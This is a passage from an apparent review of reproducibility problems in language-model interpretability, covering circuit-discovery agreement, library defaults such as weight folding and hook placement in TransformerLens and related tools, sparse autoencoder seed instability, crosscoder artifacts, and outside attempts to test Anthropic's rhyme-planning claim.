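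The same correction weakens one part of the opposing case. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%. Two circuits with that accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 92% of examples, so the reported agreement adds almost nothing to the opposing case. The evidence from shared edges and from transfer between bands doesn't depend on the agreement figures.

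Mahale's kappa is also weaker evidence than it looks. The smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. If being right means preferring the correct one of two names, as is usual for this task, those circuits were close to chance, and two circuits that answer at random will have a kappa near zero whatever they contain. The large circuits are more informative because they were right about 95% of the time and kappa still stayed below 0.05, so circuits that can do the task fail on different sentences. Some of those failures may still come from the values that the ablation inserted rather than from the circuit.

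The two results are compatible. Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed, changed the words, and tested whether a circuit found in one condition works in another. Mahale changed the method and tested whether the circuits succeed on the same sentences. One search procedure could return many versions of a single mechanism, while different procedures return circuits that behave differently. Successful transfer also doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism. The backup name movers suggest that a model can have two complete routes to the answer, and in that case a circuit containing either route would pass the transfer test. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled this out.

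Running their transfer test on Mahale's circuits, with size held equal, would bring the two closer together. But even if every circuit captured the same mechanism, a document that names early layers and one that names late layers would still give incompatible accounts of where that mechanism is.

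## What do shared software libraries decide for the researcher?

Mahale took every setting from one software library, so the study couldn't vary anything the library fixed for all runs. Most interpretability researchers also import the code that loads a model and reads its activations instead of writing it themselves. The library's default settings then become part of their method, usually without appearing in the paper.

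### What the libraries do

The company Hugging Face hosts many public models and maintains Transformers, the library that runs them. Interpretability researchers also need to read or overwrite activations while a model runs. They do this with hooks, which are pieces of code that run when the computation reaches a chosen point.

Hugging Face names the parts of each model family differently. The layers are at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in Llama. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, solved this by rewriting every supported model in one form with the same hook names. nnsight runs Hugging Face's own code and lets the user intervene in it. pyvene lets the user specify an intervention as a configuration. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) adds a thin wrapper around nnsight that gives more than 50 model variants a common set of names.

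Newer toolkits make more of the decisions. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which finds circuits with any of 13 algorithms, tests them and uses them to prune or edit the model. With four lines of code, a user can name a model and get a tested circuit, with logit difference as the default metric. If the user supplies pairs of ordinary and altered prompts, CircuitKIT by default drops every pair whose prompts differ in token length. In a test on jailbreak prompts, this removed 69 of 334 pairs.

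Up to version 2, TransformerLens's standard loading function altered a model's weights before returning the model. In April 2026, Larson's *TransformerLens 3.0* announced a new loader that wraps Hugging Face's code and keeps the original weights. Users who want the old processing have to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 4 removed the old loader in September, but CircuitKIT 1.0.0 still uses the 2.18 series of TransformerLens. "We loaded GPT-2 small in TransformerLens" can therefore refer to two different sets of weights. Both give the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding, so readers can't tell from the predictions which set a study used.

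### Centring the unembedding

A transformer's last step multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token, to produce the logits. Centring subtracts the average column from every column, which subtracts the average logit from every logit. In a model with three tokens, logits of (5, 3, 1) become (2, 0, −2). The softmax function, which converts logits $z$ into probabilities, gives the same answer after any constant $c$ comes off every logit:

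$$\frac{e^{z_t - c}}{\sum_s e^{z_s - c}} = \frac{e^{-c}\,e^{z_t}}{e^{-c}\sum_s e^{z_s}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The first token has a probability of 87% either way, and its logit is still 2 above the second token's.

Centring the weights changes attributions for a single token. Suppose head A adds (3, 3, 3) to the logits and head B adds (2, 0, −2). On the original weights, A supplies 3 of the first token's 5 and looks like the more important head. After centring, A supplies nothing and B supplies all of the 2. The reason given for centring in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* is that a component that raises every logit equally can mislead a researcher. The centred numbers are better for explaining why the first token wins, but someone trying to reproduce "head A supplies 60% of the logit" needs the uncentred ones. Work based on logit differences, such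 as the original IOI study, avoids the problem.

### Folding the value biases

The three-step account of a head by Elhage and colleagues leaves out biases, which are fixed vectors that many models add at each step. With a value bias $b_V$, the mixture at position $i$ is

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}(W_V x_j + b_V) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V\sum_j A_{ij} = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + b_V,$$

because the attention weights $A_{ij}$ sum to one. The head therefore adds the same vector, $W_O b_V$, to the residual stream whatever the input. TransformerLens's processing sets $b_V$ to zero and moves these constants into the output bias of the whole attention layer:

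$$b_O' = b_O + \sum_{\text{heads } h} W_O^h b_V^h$$

The layer's output is unchanged, but zeroing a head now has a different effect. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to a logit difference, 0.5 of it from the constant, and no later layer reacts to the ablation. Zeroing the head lowers the difference by 2.0 on the original weights but by 1.5 on the processed ones, because the constant remains in the layer's bias. Mean ablation gives the same result on both, because the head's average includes the constant on the original weights and the layer's bias supplies it on the processed ones.

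Setting some attention weights to zero without rescaling the others causes a similar mismatch, because the weights no longer sum to one. The original head loses part of its constant, while the processed model keeps all of it. These results must therefore differ whenever the constant affects the metric, but the algebra doesn't show by how much in a real circuit.

### LayerNorm and the mean of a vector

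Before an attention or MLP block in GPT-2 reads the residual stream, LayerNorm rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, multiplies each entry by a learned number in $\gamma$ and adds a learned number from $\beta$. The block then multiplies by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. Writing $\hat{x}$ for the vector after the first two steps, we get

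$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \bigl(W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\bigr)\hat{x} + (W\beta + b),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Folding means storing the two brackets on the right as the new weights and bias. It can give a value bias to a model that had none, such as GPT-Neo. The value-bias step then moves that into the layer's output bias too, so zero ablation can differ even in models without value biases of their own.

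Since every LayerNorm starts by subtracting the mean, adding the same number to every entry of the residual stream has no effect on later layers. TransformerLens's processing therefore also subtracts the mean from everything that the heads and MLP blocks write. This leaves the predictions alone but changes the lengths of vectors and the angles between them. Here are two invented head outputs:

| | First output | Second output | Length of each | Cosine |
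|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 3, 2) | 3.74 | 0.71 |
| Centred weights | (1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) | 1.41 | −1 |

A researcher comparing the two heads would call them similar using the original weights, but opposite using the centred ones. The description based on the centred weights is closer to what later layers receive.

Centring a model's weights would change its predictions if the model uses RMSNorm, as Llama, Qwen2 and T5 do (*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, 2026). RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries without subtracting the mean, so centring changes what the next block receives. For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 2) into (1.39, 0.46, 0.93), but turns the centred version, (1, −1, 0), into (1.22, −1.22, 0). LayerNorm, before $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are applied, turns both into (1.22, −1.22,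 0). For RMSNorm models, TransformerLens's documentation says to fold $\gamma$ with centring and bias folding turned off. Centring the unembedding is still valid if the logits go straight into a softmax.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* measured the effect of folding and centring on a real analysis. It listed the 60 strongest links between heads in GPT-2 small, using the original weights and then the processed ones. With the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced to estimate how much one head uses another's output, only 16 of the 60 links appeared in both lists. Among links from one head's output to another's query weights, which help determine where the second head attends, only one of 20 did. With the paper's own measure, the projection kernel, 57 of the 60 did. The comparison covers one model, but a diagram of composition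 scores is hard to reproduce without a record of how the weights were processed.

Centring the unembedding also changes cosines. In the same model, it reduced the average cosine between a token's unembedding vector and the mean of all such vectors from 0.518 to −0.005. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) processes the weights partly so that cosines average zero, which makes a high value meaningful.

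TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes attributions from unprocessed weights as "different (wrong)". This is true if the calculation leaves out $\gamma$, but a calculation that applies all of LayerNorm gets the same logit differences from processed or unprocessed weights.

Processing cannot remove the division by $\sigma(x)$, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes as one scalar per position. Ablating a large component changes $\sigma(x)$, which rescales every other component's contribution. According to TransformerLens's notes, *further comments*, researchers can mostly treat this number as constant, except when a circuit makes up a good fraction of the residual stream.

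### Tokens, hooks and rounding

The old TransformerLens loader adds a beginning-of-sequence token to most prompts, even for models trained without one. According to comments in its source code, reproduced in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state, and most off-by-one position errors come from this setting. In "The old keys here", counting from zero, "keys" is at position 2 without the extra token and at position 3 with it. If the token is added, code meant to patch "keys" at position 2 will change "old" instead.

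The extra token can also change how the model behaves. In tests by Yang and colleagues, an automatically added first token protected Llama 2 7B from the ROME edits that broke GPT-2 XL. TransformerLens's old loader adds such a token for GPT-2, but Hugging Face's tokenizer does not. According to TransformerLens's *Releases*, version 2.9 stopped adding the token by default for the Bloom family, and version 2.11 did the same for Qwen models, so upgrading the library could change a Qwen experiment's input even if the researcher's code stayed the same.

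The placement of a library's hooks determines where a measurement happens. In CircuitKIT, an MLP "neuron" is by default one of the entries that the block reads from or writes to the residual stream. An optional setting uses the block's hidden units instead, which Seth and colleagues acknowledge is what most researchers mean by the word. There are typically four times as many hidden units as residual entries, so "We removed 30% of the neurons" describes different operations under the two settings.

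An update to another library can also change what a hook reads. Hugging Face's layers used to return a tuple whose first item was the activations, so researchers extracted them with `output[0]`. Version 4.54 of Transformers made the layers of Llama and Qwen return the activations directly. In an array ordered by sentence, `output[0]` selects the first sentence, so the same code can run without an error but patch only that sentence in a batch of 50. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

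Attention patterns depend on the attention kernel, the low-level routine that computes attention. Fast kernels such as Flash Attention never store the full pattern, so nnterp has to switch to a slower one before a user can read or edit it. The two kernels compute the same function but may round differently. Dumas doesn't measure whether the switch affects any finding.

The effect of numerical precision has been measured for at least one model, Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. A tiny rounding error can change which subnetworks the model chooses and produce a much larger error in the output. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that in a test with 16-bit numbers, the absolute errors in the logits, compared with the original model, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is negligible beside the IOI task's average logit difference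 of 3.56, but it could matter to a search that keeps or drops thousands of connections according to very small effects. *Special Cases* recommends skipping weight processing or using more precise numbers.

### Comparable, but not independent

Sharing a library has advantages. Seth and colleagues ran six circuit-finding algorithms on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, using the same prompts, metric and target size. They scored each circuit twice, first replacing all activations outside it with activations from altered prompts, then setting them to zero. A score of 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour. They also counted how many of 15 heads from the published circuit were among each algorithm's top 15 components.

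| Algorithm | Score with altered prompts | Score with zeros | Published heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 |

These numbers all come from the same tests. If they had come from six repositories with six ablation methods, nobody could have told whether the algorithms or the tests caused the differences. CD-T's circuit scores well on both tests, though its top 15 components are mostly MLP blocks and include none of the published heads.

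The toolkit still influences the ranking. ACDC normally keeps a variable number of connections, which CircuitKIT converts into a fixed number of components. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's low scores to this conversion, not to its search. The scores with zeros could also depend on how value biases are treated.

A library with many users also has more people looking for its bugs than a private script does. But when two teams use the same version with the same defaults, they share its processed weights, its extra token and any bug that nobody has found. Agreement between their results is evidence against a mistake in either team's own analysis, but little evidence that the shared code is correct. The library fault that crashed one of Mahale's search objectives was visible, whereas a hook in the wrong place returns plausible numbers, so the error is harder to notice.

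A second library provides a better check, as Peter and colleagues showed when two packages disagreed about integrated gradients. For transformers, this check has recently become weaker in one respect. TransformerLens 2 and nnsight ran separately written versions of a model, so agreement between them was evidence that TransformerLens's version was faithful. The new TransformerLens loader and nnsight both run Hugging Face's code. Comparing them still tests the hooks, but a mistake in Hugging Face's version of the model would affect both. However, the new design removes the differences between TransformerLens's copies and the Hugging Face originals, which Larson calls "a latent source of bugs". Release notes for versions 2.9 and 2.10 list accuracy improvements to those copies, but not their size.

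### Tests that catch errors

The most basic test is to run the same text through the original model and the library's version and compare the outputs. TransformerLens 3 does this for each supported architecture. If the library has processed the weights, the comparison should use probabilities rather than logits, because centring the unembedding shifts the logits even when the copy is correct. If the outputs disagree, TransformerLens can load the model with the old hook names but unprocessed weights, which helps to show whether the hooks or the processing caused the error.

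Matching outputs show that the model is correct, but the hooks may still be wrong. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one and that interventions change the output. These checks detected the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks and warns that they may miss subtle bugs.

Researchers can add two tests of their own patching code. The first patches a run with its own activations, which should leave the output exactly the same. If the output changes, the code is reading from one place and writing to another, or altering the numbers in between. A hook that does nothing also passes this test, so the second test replaces the whole residual stream after one layer, at every position, with the stream from another prompt of the same length. In a standard transformer, the output should then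 match that prompt's output, because the later layers have no other input.

The `output[0]` bug shows why both tests need more than one sentence in the batch. With only one, the faulty code patches everything it should and passes both tests. With two, it still passes the first test because it puts the first sentence's own activations back, but it fails the second because the other sentence's output doesn't change.

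Library developers don't always manage to keep their tests running. TransformerLens' *Contributing* guide warns that the acceptance tests for the old loader were quarantined during version 3 because tests were interfering with one another. Changes to the loader's internals were therefore "essentially untested at the acceptance level", while existing research code could still depend on the loader.

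## Do sparse autoencoder results survive being rebuilt?

Tests like these check code that reads or changes activations. They are not enough for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is itself a network that researchers have to train before they can measure anything with it. Someone who rebuilds an SAE from its description gets new weights, and the new SAE may split the same activations into different features.

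### What the equations leave open

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use SAEs to look for directions that each stand for one concept. An SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Apart from notation, this is the form in *BehaviorBox* (2025), which uses an SAE to compare language models. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per feature, usually far more entries than $x$ has, and most should be zero on any given input. Each entry sets how much of that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, goes into the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. In the original recipe, training minimises

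$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the L1 penalty, which pushes activations towards zero. Newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each input, and BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch.

A paper can print all of this and still omit choices that change the result, such as the scale of the activations. Suppose a single feature, with a direction of length 1, has to reconstruct a signal of strength $a$. Minimising $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives a feature activation of $f = a - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2$, a signal of 2 shrinks to 1 and a signal of 0.9 disappears. If the researcher multiplies all activations by 10 before training and leaves $\lambda$ at 2, the weaker signal becomes 9 and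 shrinks only to 8. Real scales vary far more than this. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports feature activations in the hundreds to thousands for Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, and in single digits for Pythia-160M.

The length of the decoder directions matters for a similar reason. An activation of 2 on a direction of length 1 gives the same reconstruction as an activation of 0.02 on a direction of length 100, but the second incurs a hundredth of the penalty. Training could therefore reduce the penalty just by lengthening the directions. Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) note that the standard recipe prevents this by fixing every direction at length 1, citing Anthropic's 2023 paper on dictionary learning.

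Biases cause trouble mainly when someone reuses an SAE. Some programs subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding and others don't. Adjusting $b_{\text{enc}}$ converts one form into the other, but loading published weights with the wrong convention shifts the input to every feature.

Features can also die, meaning they never activate and so get no gradient. Many recipes add a loss term to revive them. For their BatchTopK SAE on Apertus-8B, van der Ben and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it had not activated in 50 batches, about 205,000 tokens, and gave the revival term a weight of 1/32. They list no revival term for their SAE with an L1 penalty.

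Researchers may also filter the training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) removed the beginning-of-sequence token and every activation more than ten times the reference size, but they mention this only in an appendix.

The remaining choice is the random seed, which sets the initial weights. It looks like the least important of all.

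### Same data, different seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed. Features have no natural order, so comparing the two SAEs required pairing up their features. Paulo and Belrose did this with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, running it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

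Only 42% of the features matched between the first two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia-160M. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. With seven more SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap decreased with dictionary size and increased with training time.

Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features recur, but they used smaller SAEs and an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the L1 penalty than with TopK, even at the same sparsity, so the earlier result was partly due to the training method.

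SAEs can also agree because they share an unreported seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose privately that it had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Another group had already used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million. With a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features were shared under nearly the same rule at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, even though reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million.

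Even those percentages may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues also write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and that they used each activation once, in batches of 2,048. These statements seem to conflict, because five million activations fill about 2,400 such batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. Readers would have to check the code to find out whether the smallest SAE had less data, less training or both.

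Two SAEs can learn different features and still carry the same information. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Gleb Gerasimov and others found in 2026 that features which change with the seed add little to the reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. SAEs can represent the same plane in activation space using different directions within it. This fits Paulo and Belrose's conclusion that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features a model really uses.

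### Features that wrongly appeared in only one model

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic introduced a version of the crosscoder that works like an SAE trained on two models at once. It is meant to show what changes when a base model becomes a chat model. Each feature $j$ has one activation $f_j$ but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$. If the base direction has zero length, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

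Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that the L1 penalty can produce this pattern by itself. The penalty for one feature is proportional to

$$f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right).$$

Suppose a concept has strength 2 in the chat model and 0.9 in the base model, with $\lambda = 2$ as before. Each side behaves like the single feature above. The chat side shrinks to 1 and the base side to zero, so the concept looks exclusive to the chat model even though the base model has it at almost half the strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

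The same error can arise in a second way. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with one feature that has both directions, or with two features that have one direction each. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not favour the shared feature.

BatchTopK largely fixes both problems. It doesn't penalize the length of a direction, so a weak signal in the base model can survive. It also limits how many features can be active, so using two where one would do wastes one of the available slots.

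To identify the spurious cases, Minder and colleagues found the factor by which to multiply each supposedly chat-only feature's contribution to best fit the chat model's activations. They did the same for the base model, then divided the base model's factor by the chat model's. In the example, the factors are 2 for the chat model and 0.9 for the base model, so the ratio is 0.45. A feature absent from the base model would have a ratio near zero. They also applied the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error, and this showed which of the two routes was responsible.

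On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the L1 crosscoder failed, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in L1 crosscoders that other researchers had trained, so a fault in their own training run is unlikely to be the cause.

They then added features to the base model's activations, ran the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over nine early tokens with either crosscoder. Direction length identified the important features better with BatchTopK, where the half that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap and the other half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most specific to the chat model did no better than the other half. The L1 crosscoder had captured the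 difference between the models about as well, but its chat-only label was misleading.

The L1 penalty therefore makes SAE features more repeatable across seeds but crosscoder labels less trustworthy. A researcher who chose a training method for repeatability alone would have picked L1, despite its false crosscoder labels.

### The coffee feature

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and steered the model with them. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt tested the same claims on Llama 3.1 8B using Llama Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders with 32,768 features for each of the model's 32 layers.

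The rebuild reproduced the basic results. Feature 9463 in layer 18, which an automatic labeller had described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Its activation rose across four groups of sentences, from ones about physics and beetles to ones about cappuccino. Steering with the feature at a coefficient of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

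Other features were less predictable:

- A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead.
- A feature labelled as references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee, doesn't respond to "coffee" alone but does respond to "cup of poison".
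- A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2.
- A feature for coffee's effects on health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, but hot tea at 6 and 8.

Layer 18 alone has five coffee features, and their labels didn't predict which coffee-related words would activate each one most. A feature labelled as being about discussions of climate change was active on 97% of tokens.

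These cases show that a label needs checking before anyone relies on it, but not how often labels fail, since Ronge and colleagues chose the examples and say they lacked the resources to be representative. The steering results are also single outputs, generated with one seed and a temperature of 0.5, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. Others can get "soccer" again by using the same seed, but that doesn't show how often the word would appear with other seeds.

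It is also unclear what a coefficient of 2 means. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) gives the simplest definition, which adds the coefficient times the feature's direction to the activations. The appendix of Ronge and colleagues seems to describe the same operation. Their main text instead describes adding the feature's current output times the coefficient. Anthropic's researchers set a feature to a multiple of its maximum activation. For an invented feature whose maximum is 10, the three definitions give very different interventions:

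| Meaning of "steer by 2" | Amount added when the feature is silent | Amount added when its activation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 2 times the direction | 2 | 2 |
| Add 2 times the current output | 0 | 1 |
| Set to 2 times the maximum | 20 | 19.5 |

If the tennis feature did not activate on "My favorite sport is", the second definition would have changed nothing, so the appendix probably describes the code more accurately.

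Choosing features by their labels may also explain some of the failures. Labels come from the texts that activate a feature, and Anthropic's researchers found that activation predicts the effect of removing a feature much less well than an attribution score does. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov argued in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpretability, cites their paper as evidence that careful method can make a tool useful after negative results.

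### How researchers score an explanation

Nobody can read millions of features, so one language model writes a description of each feature from texts that activate it, and another tests the description. Four scores are common:

- **Simulation**: the scorer reads the description and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
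- **Detection**: the scorer decides which whole texts activate the feature. The score is 1 if it separates them perfectly from the others and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing.
- **Fuzzing**: the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. The scale is the same as for detection.
- **Purity**: the scorer rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express it.

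Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the same feature keeps its score when other settings change. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and varied four settings one at a time: four collections of texts, five random draws of example texts, two models to write the description, and four wordings of the description (the original and three paraphrases).

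Their main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here are two invented cases in which two features each get two scores:

| Scores for feature A | Scores for feature B | Estimated ICC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.96 |
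| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.3 and 0.7 | −1 |

In the first case, feature A is clearly better explained. In the second, each feature averages 0.5 and all the variation is noise. The true ratio can't be negative, but an estimate can be if the features' averages are more alike than noise alone would make them.

Paraphrasing had little effect on simulation scores, with an ICC of 0.86 on Pythia-160M and 0.93 on Apertus-8B. With new draws of examples, the ICC fell to −0.02 and −0.05. For one feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Detection was the most stable score overall, although its ICC across draws was only 0.18 and 0.07. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording changed.

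Van der Ben and colleagues write that the draw of examples accounts for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia-160M and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%, but their full table gives 50% and 2%. With either pair of figures, a difference between two papers' scores could easily come from the examples rather than the SAEs.

The draw effect is suspiciously large, though. Independent draws for 239 features should largely average out, but the mean simulation score on Pythia-160M was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. On Apertus-8B the five draws ranked in the same order, with similar means. Something common to all the features must have changed from draw to draw. Perhaps each seed picked the same positions from every feature's ranked list of texts. The published prompt also calls for one number per text, although van der Ben and colleagues define simulation by token. If they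 ran that prompt, each correlation rests on far fewer numbers than the definition implies. The experiment shows that this pipeline is unstable, but another pipeline might be less so.

The ranking of the features also changed between draws, which a shift affecting every feature equally would not cause. On both models, the ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as little as two random lists of ten from the 239 features would, which is 0.4 features on average.

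Van der Ben and colleagues are more cautious about differences between collections of texts, because these can be real. For example, a feature that responds to program code may deserve a different score on Wikipedia. On Pythia-160M, one feature's description changed from products and services to disclosures and directives when the examples came from Wikipedia, and its simulation score fell from 0.81 to 0.44. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections dominated by web text, where feature specialisation is a less likely explanation.

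They could only compare overall distributions of scores across architectures, because features in different SAEs don't correspond. They also caution that small differences between these distributions don't prove that the architectures are equally interpretable.

### Unstable dictionaries and unstable scores

Retraining an SAE can change which features it learns. Even without retraining, scoring the SAE again can give an unchanged feature a different score, which undermines different claims than a change in the features does.

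If the dictionary is the only thing that changes between training runs, findings about a released SAE still hold. Anyone can download Llama Scope and check that feature 9463 responds to coffee in Japanese. Claims about a model's complete set of features are less reliable, because a count of its features for deception, or a statement that it has none, could change if the SAE were retrained with a different seed.

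If only the score is unstable, measured activations and steering effects still hold, because neither depends on the score. A difference in average score between two SAEs can also hold if the researchers use the same texts and scorer for both and repeat the draws. A list of the ten most interpretable features is unreliable without repeated draws, as is a comparison between papers that used different examples.

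Paulo and Belrose argue that many features found with only one seed are interpretable, so a single sparse autoencoder misses some features worth having. In one of their examples, a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations has a detection score of 0.87, while the closest feature from the other seed scores 0.56. But they picked such pairs because one score was high and the other low, which also favours pairs whose scores differ by chance. Their score distributions over thousands of features are better evidence, and a significant fraction of the features found with only one seed scored well there too.

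## Can outsiders reproduce findings made on closed models?

The model and the sparse autoencoders behind the coffee feature are public, but several well-known interpretability findings come from models whose weights a company keeps private. Outsiders can't rerun those experiments and can only test the same claim on a different model. If the result differs, the model or the tools could be the reason, or the original claim could be wrong.

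Since 2025 several groups have tested one such claim, that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes.

### The original experiment

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could do this by improvising, writing most of the line and choosing a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, choosing "rabbit" first and writing a line that leads to it.

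To find out which, they trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 30 million features. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input, and in a CLT those features can also write to later layers. With the CLT, they drew an attribution graph, which traces how the active features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

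In the graph, features for the sound of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active on the newline between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second. Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed these two features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The predicted last word changed only when they did this at the newline. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words in the middle of the line, as expected if the model was planning. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

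"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems studied, and getting satisfying insight from its graphs for about a quarter of the prompts tried.

Anthropic published the paper and interactive versions of the graphs, but not the model or the transcoder. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out that the steering strength and the baseline probabilities are missing too.

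### Three claims in one

Jacopin's study, which began as a submission to a workshop's reproducibility track, splits the finding into three claims:

- Steering works at only one position.
- That position is the newline.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim could also be true of an improvising model if the one effective position is right next to the rhyme, so the evidence of planning comes from the other two claims.

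Jacopin tested the claims on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six public CLTs. There were seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme. One prompt was a four-line poem whose third line ends in "about" and whose fourth stops just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about", injected a feature for "around", and measured the probability that "around" came next. The test covered every token position and eight steering strengths.

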